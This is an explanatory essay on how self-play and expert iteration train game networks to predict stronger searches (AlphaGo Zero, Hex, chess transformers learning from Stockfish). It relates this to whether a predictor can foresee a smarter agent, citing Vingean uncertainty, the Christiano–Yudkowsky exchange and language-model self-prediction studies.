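# Self-play training and the prediction of a smarter outside opponent

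## The question and the terms it needs

Self-play training builds strong game programs by having a program play both sides of many games, from which a neural network learns which moves are worth considering. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, the network became strong as it learned, largely by predicting the moves of a player stronger than itself. Self-play training is therefore relevant to an older question, whether anyone can predict an agent smarter than they are. Writers on artificial intelligence usually discuss that question using chess as an example.

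### Deep Blue and its programmers

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in 1997. The match was close, with a score of 3.5 to 2.5 according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Arbital's *Deep Blue*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, credits the program with the first superhuman chess, measured against the best human player of the time.

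The people who wrote Deep Blue could not play at that level. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, in any position, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. So in building a program that outplayed them, the programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves. But they knew how the program chose its moves and that it would steer towards winning positions, and they could predict a win with more confidence than any of the moves leading to it.

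The general rule is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a superhumanly intelligent character. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule applies only where perfect play is out of reach, so it fails for noughts and crosses, where an adult already knows the best move. It also assumes that predictors rely on their own judgement and a limited amount of computation, without machine aid. A reader commenting on the entry points out that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper, but that person would be running Deep Blue by hand, far too slowly to finish a game.

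*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) puts the argument as a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. The proof also treats the predictor's ability as fixed. A predictor that grew more capable while learning to predict would not contradict the proof, and AlphaGo Zero's network seems to be such a predictor.

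### Vingean uncertainty and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take while being fairly sure that they will achieve its goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky cannot predict each turn, but he is confident about where the car will end up because he believes that his friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route, and knows the streets. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, replaces the driver with the chess program Stockfish 17, whose moves are hard to guess even though the winner of the match is easy to guess.

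A forecast of a game's result need not follow from forecasts of its moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. A spectator watches Deep Blue play and, in every position, assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue plays by drawing a move at random from those probabilities. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but very different expectations about who will win.

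Suppose the spectator always assigns a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look poor, and is well calibrated, meaning that such moves are played 5 percent of the time. In a game of 40 moves, Deep Blue and RandomBlue will each play about two of them. Deep Blue chooses its two because its search rates each above every alternative, so the spectator should conclude that they are better than they look. RandomBlue chooses its two at random, so they are probably as bad as they look.

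This only works because the spectator has limited computing power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that classical Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. If such a reasoner knows that an agent will act rationally, it also knows which optimal policy the agent will follow. It could work out Deep Blue's move in each position and assign that move probability one, so RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. The spectator can't do this, so it has to hold a belief about Deep Blue's competence separately from any list of likely moves.

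RandomBlue's strength depends on who supplies the probabilities. A spectator who knows only the rules can assign 5 percent to each of 20 legal moves and still be calibrated, and the resulting player chooses uniformly at random. Yudkowsky had used an earlier version of this example, with himself as the spectator and Kasparov as the player. A commenter on his post *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) observed that this was one point on a continuum. Probabilities from a stronger chess player would make a stronger randomised player, and probabilities from a spectator who had solved chess would make a perfect one. Self-play programs contain something very close to the spectator in this thought experiment, a component that only assigns probabilities to moves and that improves with training.

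### Terms from game programs

That component is the policy network, a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move. A program can play from it directly by choosing the most probable move, or by drawing a move at random according to those probabilities, as RandomBlue does. AlphaGo Zero's network has a second output, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained to predict the winner of the game (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

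Networks of this sort learn from examples. Each example pairs a position with a label, the answer the network should have given. Here the label is the move, or the move probabilities, of the agent the network is learning to predict. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the label. When the labels come from an expert's choices, this is called imitation learning.

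Tree search is a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. The usual kind in this field is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds its picture of a position out of many simulated continuations. In the version that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, take as their starting point, every simulation starts from the current position and follows the moves with the highest value of

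r/n + c√(log N / n)

where n is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, r is the total reward they brought, N is the number that passed through the position, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well so far. The right-hand term favours moves that the search has hardly tried. When a simulation leaves the part of the tree already built, it plays random moves to the end of the game, and the result updates the counts for every move along the way. After a set number of simulations (10,000 per move in their experiments on the board game Hex) the program plays the move it has explored most. A policy network can improve all this by steering the simulations towards moves that it already considers likely.

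Self-play means producing training games by having a program play against itself, so it needs no human opponents or archive of human games. Anthony and colleagues gave the name "expert iteration" to the combination of self-play, search and imitation. A fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slower search, the expert, and the search then uses the improved apprentice.

Top-move accuracy is the share of positions in which the predictor's most probable move is the one the agent played. Elo ratings measure playing strength. Under the usual formula, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, and one with a 400-point lead wins about ten in eleven. A predictor can improve on one measure without improving on the other, because top-move accuracy counts every miss equally, whether the predictor preferred an equally good move or a losing one. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues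 trained one network on the single move that a tree search chose, and another on the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The two networks missed the search's chosen move in 47.0 and 47.7 percent of positions, and the one that missed slightly more often was the stronger player by about 50 Elo points.

### The inference from AlphaGo Zero

With these terms in place, the line of thought that runs from AlphaGo Zero to the prediction of smarter agents has four steps.

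1. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's policy network to choose moves only by predicting a player stronger than the network, namely the same network with tree search added.
2. The network became a strong player.
3. So training in prediction can raise a predictor towards the level of a player it started well below.
4. So a predictor might come to foresee an agent smarter than itself through the same kind of training.

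The premises closely follow a description by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The network learns to predict what the whole program will eventually decide, and because the search improves as the network does, the network's target keeps changing. Christiano was looking for a way to make AI systems more capable without spoiling their aims, and he does not draw the conclusion in step 4. DeepMind (2017) made the conclusion sound natural, though, by describing the program as learning from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself".

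Step 2 needs a qualification, because the network became strong without becoming an exact predictor of its target. In Silver and colleagues' final tests, the network alone rated 3,055 Elo, slightly below an earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, while the network with search rated 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000 against the player it had learned to predict.

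The inference also runs together three claims that deserve separate treatment.

One claim is that exact prediction is enough for competence. This is the Deep Blue argument again, and it is hard to dispute for board games, since anyone who knows the right move can make it. It is less obvious elsewhere, since foreseeing a sprinter's every stride would not make a spectator fast. Yudkowsky goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, where he argues that the task language models are trained on, predicting text that people have written, is harder than the task of being a human. If he is right, a perfect predictor would need more ability than the people it predicts.

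Prediction and competence also generally rise together over the whole course of training. The Hex result shows, however, that when two networks differ only slightly in accuracy, the less accurate one can be the stronger player. A network that starts with random weights and ends up matching a strong search in most positions will have become a much better player, and someone can accept this and still doubt the inference.

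The claim still at issue is that self-play training carries over to predicting outside agents, whose choices are not computed from the predictor's own network or search. Deep Blue was an outside agent to a human spectator, and a superintelligence built by someone else would be one to every existing predictor. AlphaGo Zero's success does not establish the claim, because the program never had to predict anyone else in training. Silver and colleagues compared it with a network trained on human games, which predicted professional players' moves more accurately even though AlphaGo Zero was much stronger. This shows that a program can get stronger without gaining an equal grasp of how others play, but it does not settle what would happen with a stronger outsider, because professionals are weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

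Theory does not settle the matter either, because whether good data is enough to predict an outside agent depends on the circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who knows the results of every decision an agent could take in one environment and wants to predict its choice in another. The paper assumes that the agent is competent and picks whatever its internal model of the world rates best. In the paper's example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments and must then treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite treatments, so the observer cannot tell which one the AI will choose. In other cases, the same mathematics lets the observer rule out some decisions, and sometimes all but one.

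### Five conditions

AlphaGo Zero trained under five unusually favorable conditions that a predictor facing an outside agent may lack. Removing them one at a time can show how much of its success depends on each.

1. The target is the learner's own search. The network predicts a calculation that it helps to steer, so its present opinions already shape the answer. An outside agent may choose by some quite different method.
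2. Labels are unlimited. The program can run its search on any position and get an answer, at no cost beyond computing time. Someone studying an outside agent may have only a record of past choices, in situations that the agent or chance selected.
3. Both sides share the rules. The search works out the consequences of a move from the exact rules of Go, and the network learns from games under those same rules. An outside agent may know things about the world that the predictor does not.
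4. The other player is a copy. In self-play, the opponent whose replies the search has to anticipate uses the same network and the same search. A stranger may reply in ways that no copy would.
5. Nothing resists being predicted. The search does not change its move because the network has guessed it. An agent with something to lose might, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that forecasting agents who adapt in this way is a different kind of problem and not merely a harder one, because the prediction itself alters what they do. That argument concerns AI systems at work among many adapting parties, and a two-player game is a much simpler place to test it.

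## How expert iteration trains a network on its own search

Anthony and colleagues and DeepMind developed expert iteration independently, the first group for Hex and the second for Go.

### One round of the loop

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the first to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Anthony and colleagues start with an apprentice network for Hex and an expert search that uses it. Each round has four steps.

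1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program picks out positions from them. It takes only one position per game, because positions from the same game are too alike to count as separate examples.
2. The expert searches each of these positions, and the program records the result as the label.
3. The apprentice trains on the pairs of positions and labels until its own answers come close to the expert's.
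4. The program rebuilds the expert around the new apprentice, and the next round begins.

The search examines one position in depth but keeps nothing for the next game. Training the network on the search's results also changes its answers in similar positions that no search has examined, so later searches don't have to start from scratch. The network can't look ahead, so without the search it would have no better player to copy.

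The rules of the game are the only outside input. They determine which moves are legal and who has won. Even in the first round of the Hex experiments, when the expert was a plain tree search with no network, the rules determined the winner of each randomly played game.

### How the network steers the search

A plain tree search has to try each move several times before it can tell which ones are promising. The network's probabilities help it start with better moves. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to each move's score in the search, equal to 100 times the network's probability for the move, divided by one more than the number of visits to that move so far. A move with probability 0.6 therefore starts with a bonus of 60, which far outweighs the rest of its score. The bonus falls to about 0.6 after 100 visits and 0.06 after 1,000, so the search depends less on the network and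 more on simulation results as visits accumulate.

AlphaGo Zero uses a similar rule. At each position in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + w · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, n(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it from this position, N is the total for all moves, and w is a constant. Q(a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations went on to reach. When a simulation arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. It gives probabilities for the next moves and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), which then counts towards the average for every move along the path. Silver and colleagues dropped the random play to the end of the game, so except where a simulation reaches a finished game, the search relies entirely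 on the network's judgement of positions.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search first runs most of its simulations on A. If the positions that follow A turn out worse than they looked, and those that follow B turn out well, Q(B) rises above Q(A) and the simulations shift to B. After 1,600 simulations, the search might have tried A 200 times, B 1,300 times and C 100 times. The label is each move's share of the visits, which is 0.125 for A, 0.8125 for B and 0.0625 for C.

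These shares are usually better than the network's first guess because they take account of what happens next. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest Q, which improves play as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. If the network consistently misjudges some type of position, the search can carry the mistake into the label.

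The visit shares also keep a trace of the network's first guess. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they come close to an explicit formula:

π(a) ≈ λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here π(a) is move a's share in the label, and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The factor λ equals w√N / (N + m), where m is the number of legal moves. In the example, suppose w is 1 and the search settles on values of 0.39 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C. Then λ is about 0.025, α is about 0.509, and the formula gives shares of roughly 0.13, 0.81 and 0.06, very close to the visit counts. The search gives C a much higher value than A but visits it only half as often, because the network initially gave C a sixth of A's probability. As the number of simulations grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the network's first guess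 has less effect on the label.

A move that no simulation tries gets no benefit from the search. Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of visit counts, and it matters most when there are few simulations and many legal moves. An empty Go board offers 361 points and a pass, so 1,600 simulations spread evenly would try each move only four or five times. AlphaGo Zero partly guards against neglecting moves by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25 percent, into the network's probabilities at the position where the search starts. This gives a move that the network wrongly dismisses some chance of being tried.

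### What the network learns from each position

AlphaGo Zero's training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's two outputs are from their labels:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², measures the error in the network's prediction of the winner. Here v is the value the network gives the position, and z is 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8², or 0.64.

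The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the label π, which lists the search's probabilities. The dot means that each entry of π is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the matching entry of p and the results are added. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes the term positive. The term is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search strongly prefers.

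In the last term, θ is the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and the constant c is 0.0001. This term discourages very large weights, which tend to come with memorising examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new positions.

In the three-move example, the cross-entropy before training is

−(0.125 log 0.6 + 0.8125 log 0.3 + 0.0625 log 0.1) ≈ 0.06 + 0.98 + 0.14 ≈ 1.19

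Move B accounts for most of it. The lowest the network can reach is about 0.60, when its probabilities equal the label exactly. The floor is above zero because the search itself divided its visits among three moves. (After the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero's search puts all its probability on the most-visited move. The floor is then zero.)

The network gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a move's score is the network's probability for that move minus the label. This difference is 0.475 for A, −0.5125 for B and 0.0375 for C. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which pushes B's score up, A's down almost as strongly, and C's down a little.

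The network uses the same weights for every position, so training cannot simply store the answer for this one. A change to the weights that helps in this position may hurt in others, and the changes that last are mostly those that help in many positions. AlphaGo Zero's final training run used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion training examples, counting repeats.

The labels come from a slightly older version of the learner. Silver and colleagues let a new network generate the self-play games only if it won more than 55 percent of a 400-game match, played with search, against the current best network. Each round of self-play produced 25,000 games, and training drew on the latest 500,000, so examples could be up to 20 rounds old.

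### Hex: matching the search and then improving it

The Hex experiments allow a direct comparison between a network and the search it copied. Anthony and colleagues trained their first networks on the search's choices in 100,000 positions.

They report "top-1 prediction errors" of 47.0 and 47.7 percent for the two networks, and top-3 errors of 65.4 and 65.7 percent. But a network's top-3 error cannot be higher than its top-1 error, because if its first three guesses all miss the search's move, its first guess has missed it too. The figures are almost certainly accuracies, meaning that the networks' first guess matched the search's move in 47 to 48 percent of positions.

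On this reading, the network that learned from visit shares was both stronger and slightly more accurate than the one that learned from the other kind of label, so the Hex result no longer shows a less accurate network playing better. In Go, however, when Silver and colleagues combined the policy and value outputs in a single network, it predicted moves slightly less accurately than separate networks did but played about 600 Elo points better with search.

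Anthony and colleagues then trained the stronger Hex network on three more batches of 100,000 moves, which added 120 Elo points. It played 162 games against the search it had learned from and won 87, or 54 percent, a result chance could easily produce between equal players. The network chose each move after a single evaluation, while the search ran 10,000 simulations. An earlier project had trained a network in much the same way on 800,000 searched moves from Atari video games, but that network performed much worse than the search.

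So a network can catch up with a fixed search, at least in Hex, without agreeing with it on every move. The first networks failed to predict more than half of the search's moves. The final one probably still missed many, but if so, that did not make it weaker than the search overall.

The next step was to put the network back into the search, which then won 97 percent of its games against the plain search. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56 percent of its games against the original version. The network added about 600 Elo points and the doubling about 40, although consulting the network also halved the search's speed.

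Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training because each new expert gave them better choices to learn from. A network copying a fixed search would have no obvious reason to become much stronger than that search. By the end, the Hex program won 59 percent of its games against MoHex, a champion Hex program, while using 10,000 simulations a move to MoHex's 100,000.

Anthony and colleagues also tested whether the search's labels were responsible for the network's improvement. They trained the same starting network with a second method, which learned directly from wins and losses without a search to recommend moves. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner. A search can recommend a better move in each position, while a win or loss is a single result for the whole game and doesn't show which moves led to it.

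A better network improves the search more in some positions than in others. In a master's thesis on an AlphaZero-style chess program, Rajamäe (2026) found two ways to improve the network's move probabilities with expert demonstrations. But in positions with very uncertain outcomes, where the search most needed guidance, the better probabilities had little influence because the value estimates still dominated the choice of move.

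### How far AlphaGo Zero's network fell short

AlphaGo Zero's longest training run lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games of self-play. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In the final tests, the network alone was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program.

Under the usual Elo formula, a player who trails by d points has an expected score of

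1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For a gap of 2,130 points this comes to about 1 in 211,000. Silver and colleagues print the formula with e, about 2.718, in place of 10, which would give an expected score of about 1 in 206. But they also state that a 200-point lead means winning 75 percent of games, and that fits only the version with 10.

The exact odds may be unreliable because they are based on Elo ratings from a tournament among several programs. The Elo system assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this assumption the system's central limitation and gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where the ratings are useless.

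The 2,130-point gap also overstates how far the network was from its target, because the full program had five seconds per move in the tournament, about twelve times as long as the searches that produced the labels. If each doubling of thinking time added, say, 150 points, the extra time would account for about 550 points of the gap. The network would still be far behind the search it had learned to predict.

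The first Hex network drew level with the search it learned from, but AlphaGo Zero's network did not. One difference is that the Hex network had a fixed target, a fairly weak search that judged positions by random play, while AlphaGo Zero's target improved whenever the network did. Some answers may also be hard to reach in a single pass through a network, however long it trains. In Go, a "ladder" is a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and one stone in its path can reverse the result. A ladder is easy to work out one move at a time but probably much harder to judge at a glance. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them late.

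Still, the network had learned enough to come within 90 Elo points of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, while evaluating each position only once. That version needed a full search running on 176 graphics processors.

### A label the learner could work out for itself

Silver and colleagues write the search as a function that takes the network's weights and a position and returns move probabilities. Its only other input is some random numbers, since the rules of Go are part of the program. The learner therefore already has everything that determines the label. If AlphaGo Zero's network predicts the search's choice with low confidence, the program can run the search to find out what it chooses. Running it again with the same random numbers will give the same answer.

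The program could also work out the other label, the winner, by playing the game to the end. Neither label depends on a stranger's habits, goals or knowledge. The network mispredicts the search because it has too little time or capacity to do a known calculation. In this respect the program resembles the person who predicts Deep Blue by working through its calculations on paper, but AlphaGo Zero needs only 0.4 seconds. A reasoner that already knew every consequence of what it knew would learn nothing from the labels.

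The network cannot run the search by itself, because it answers in a single pass and builds no tree. But it is part of a program that can, and this program produces its training data. Training compresses a calculation the program can already do, from about 1,600 network evaluations into one.

Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's later version of the method for several board games. On the 9×9 board, he varied how many positions each player could search during a game, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player could keep the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search. This held down to a search of a single position, where the player relies almost entirely on the network's first answer.

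Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training. He explains the result by saying that a search during play has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might encounter. Training takes a lot of computation, but every later game benefits from it.

The result supports the idea of compression, but it concerns only equal strength, and equally strong players can choose different moves. The best of these programs also played 9×9 Hex about as well as a perfect player, so there was a limit to what the networks had to learn. In larger games, it may take more training to replace the same amount of search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found strength rising with training in a similar way in the board games Connect Four and Pentago,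 but it cites only Jones for the trade between training and search.

AlphaGo Zero can compute its own training labels by running a search. A network trained to predict an outside agent would need a substitute for that search. It could collect the agent's choices and train on them, but it would have no procedure of its own guaranteed to produce the agent's choice in a new position, so the collected choices may be its only evidence of what the agent would do.

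### Christiano and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

Christiano writes in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the network "chases this moving target", meaning the search as it improves. He expects the process to approach a fixed point, where the search no longer changes the network's answer and the network has nothing more to learn from it.

If the network predicted the search perfectly, π(a) would equal p(a). By the formula for visit shares, α − Q(a) must then equal λ for every move to which the network gives any probability. All these moves must therefore have the same Q, which means the search rates them as equally good. The network and search could still play badly together if they relied on the same wrong estimates of which positions were winning. AlphaGo Zero had not reached this point when its training ended, since there was still a gap between its network and its search.

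Yudkowsky gave a different account in an exchange with Christiano about using the same approach for AI systems in general. In his view, a short search uncovers some of the details of winning moves, and learning shortens part of that work. When the network is put back into the search, the result resembles a longer and wider search. It is stronger than the original short search but weaker than a search that did all the extra work.

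Yudkowsky argues that the process depends on the rules for winning, which give every game a definite winner regardless of what the network predicts. He contrasts this with an imaginary Go network that improves its move somewhat when it runs for longer, up to a limit. A second network could learn to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, and running on from there could supply the next target. If nothing outside the networks ever checks who wins, the training has no test of whether later answers are better, and the networks would settle on whatever answers the first one drifts towards.

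Christiano agreed that his method could do no better than letting the original thinker think for as long as it liked, but he expected people who thought for long enough to reach good answers. Their disagreement was about people and future AI systems. The point is easier to settle in Go, because the rules determine a winner and each result can correct the network. A reader commenting on Christiano's post noted that someone wins a game of Go even if both sides play at random. This is how AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights. Its first games were terrible, but they had real winners, and the network could begin to learn from those results which positions were worth reaching.

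AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore depends on the objective of its search as well as on how accurately the network predicts that search. If the programmers had reversed the scoring, so that the player with less territory won, the same loop would have trained a network to predict a search that was good at losing ordinary Go. The network might have predicted that search just as accurately, but it would have played ordinary Go very badly.

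## Predicting another system's search when everything else stays the same

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a search that it helped to guide. In chess, researchers can instead train a network on labels from a separate engine's search and keep almost everything else the same. The engine can evaluate as many positions as they have computing time for. It plays by public rules and doesn't alter its moves to mislead a predictor.

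### A chess network that learns from Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest public engine, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. Positions had about 29 legal moves on average, so this produced 15.3 billion labels. Without parallel machines, the evaluations would have taken about 8,680 days.

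The learners were transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 9, 136 or 270 million weights. They contained no part of Stockfish and could not look ahead. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish chooses moves with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play once it can show that they are no better than one it has already found.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict:

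- The value of each move. To play, the program asks the network about every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.
- The value of each position. The program tries every legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
- Stockfish's best move and nothing else. This makes the network a policy network, and the program plays its most probable move.

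With labels from the same 1 million games, the smallest transformer reached a top-move accuracy of 63.0 percent when trained to predict move values, 58.5 percent with position values and 56.7 percent with best moves. This comparison favours move values, because each position yields about 29 of them but only one position value or best move. When every network got 40 million labels, the two that predicted values played about equally well, and both were about 250 Elo stronger than the one that predicted best moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label is weaker because it discards Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. That fits the Hex experiments, where labels that recorded how much the search explored each move also produced the stronger network.

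For their main results they trained on move values from all 10 million games, then held a tournament that also included AlphaZero.

| Player | Top-move accuracy | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 64.2% | 85.5% | 2,007 |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | 68.5% | 92.1% | 2,224 |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 69.4% | 93.5% | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | – | 61.0% | 1,620 |
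| AlphaZero, value network alone | – | 82.1% | 1,853 |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | – | 95.8% | 2,502 |
| Stockfish 16, the target | 100% | 99.1% | 2,706 |

A network with thirty times as many weights gained only five percentage points of top-move accuracy but nearly 300 Elo points. With labels from only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more they did not overfit, and both larger networks and larger datasets gave better results. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle scores, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

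### How far the network remained from Stockfish

The largest transformer earned a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. This doesn't show that it plays better than Stockfish, which earned 2,713 on the same site at the speed that produced the labels, because Stockfish played other programs. Against programs, the transformer earned only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its two ratings differ because people and programs rarely play each other, so the ratings may not be comparable, and because people resign lost positions where programs would keep playing.

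The tournament gives a cleaner comparison. A gap of 407 points means an expected score of about 9 percent for the transformer against Stockfish. Even that slightly overstates the network's strength, because the program sometimes let Stockfish, the system the network was trained to predict, choose the move. It did this when the network rated its top five moves all above a 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish agreed. Without this rule, the network could switch between several winning plans and finish none of them.

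Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical mistake explained most of the network's losses to other programs. In one game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. One move later, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. A search would have examined that later position before choosing the move.

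The network's strength also depended on the kind of position it had seen in training. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, the smallest transformer's rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. An expert iteration program could search the unfamiliar positions and train on the results, but the transformer had no search of its own.

Still, the transformer got closer to Stockfish than AlphaZero's networks got to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's policy network alone trailed the full program by 882 points, and its value network by 649. Size explains part of the difference, since the largest transformer has about ten times as many weights as AlphaZero's network. But the smallest transformer, with only a third as many weights as AlphaZero's network, outplayed the value network when both chose moves by comparing the values of all the options. A network can also become very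 strong by learning from its own search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project that learned from self-play with tree search and plays at grandmaster level from its policy network alone.

With enough labels, a network can learn a great deal about another system's search and become a strong player in the process, so having a target outside the learner is not a barrier by itself. In about three positions in ten, though, the network still preferred a different move from the one the search chose. Ruoss and colleagues expect larger networks and more data to close the gap eventually, but say their results do not establish this.

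### Does a system predict itself better than others can?

The chess results don't show whether an insider would have done better with the same labels. Researchers can test this directly with language models by training two models on the same facts about one of them.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) began by recording how a model answered short prompts, such as a request to continue a sentence or a number sequence. They then trained the model on questions about its own answers. For instance, it had to state the second letter of the reply it would give to a prompt, or whether that reply would be an even number. They trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model's answers. Neither model could write out its reasoning, and the tests used kinds of prompt that were not in the training.

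Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, compared with 36.6 percent for Llama. General ability can't explain this result, since each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More labelled examples did not seem to help GPT-4o predict Llama either, as its accuracy barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2 percent.

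Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would say and then reading off the letter or number. They did not look inside the models to check, but two results fit the idea. First, training GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, although it had received no new examples of self-prediction. Second, models failed when the answer was long. When asked to name the main character of a story they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common result, and the name would be hard to work out without writing the story.

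AlphaGo Zero has the same kind of advantage over an outside observer, since it can run the search it has to predict. Its network cannot run that search within a single pass, but a language model may be able to simulate a one-word reply within a single pass.

The effect was also uneven. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than an outsider did. At predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, Llama scored 74.5 percent and GPT-4o scored 76.5 percent.

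### Later tests of the self-prediction advantage

Later work has produced evidence on both sides. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one criticism, which is that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself. The researchers who raised it found no benefit from being the same model beyond that similarity.

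In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained models to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Qwen had a large advantage in predicting itself, getting the outcome exactly right in 83.4 percent of cases, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On another task, they found evidence that similarity plays a role.

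The other task was to describe what activates particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. Another model graded the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its internal activity and the target's. A good match between the two systems seems to have mattered more than the describing model's size or whether it was describing itself.

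A predictor also needed less training data when it was the same system as its target. With 0.8 percent of the training examples, Llama 3.1 8B had reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen had reached 35 percent of its own, lower final score. This advantage might shrink as labels become plentiful, but some of it remained at the end of training.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for models predicting themselves in a broader test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to predict whether a particular edit to a real user's prompt would change some odd behaviour, for example whether renaming two variables would remove a mistake about a piece of code. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself or about the other. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model,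 performed about as well as the trained models after reading only the conversation and the proposed edit.

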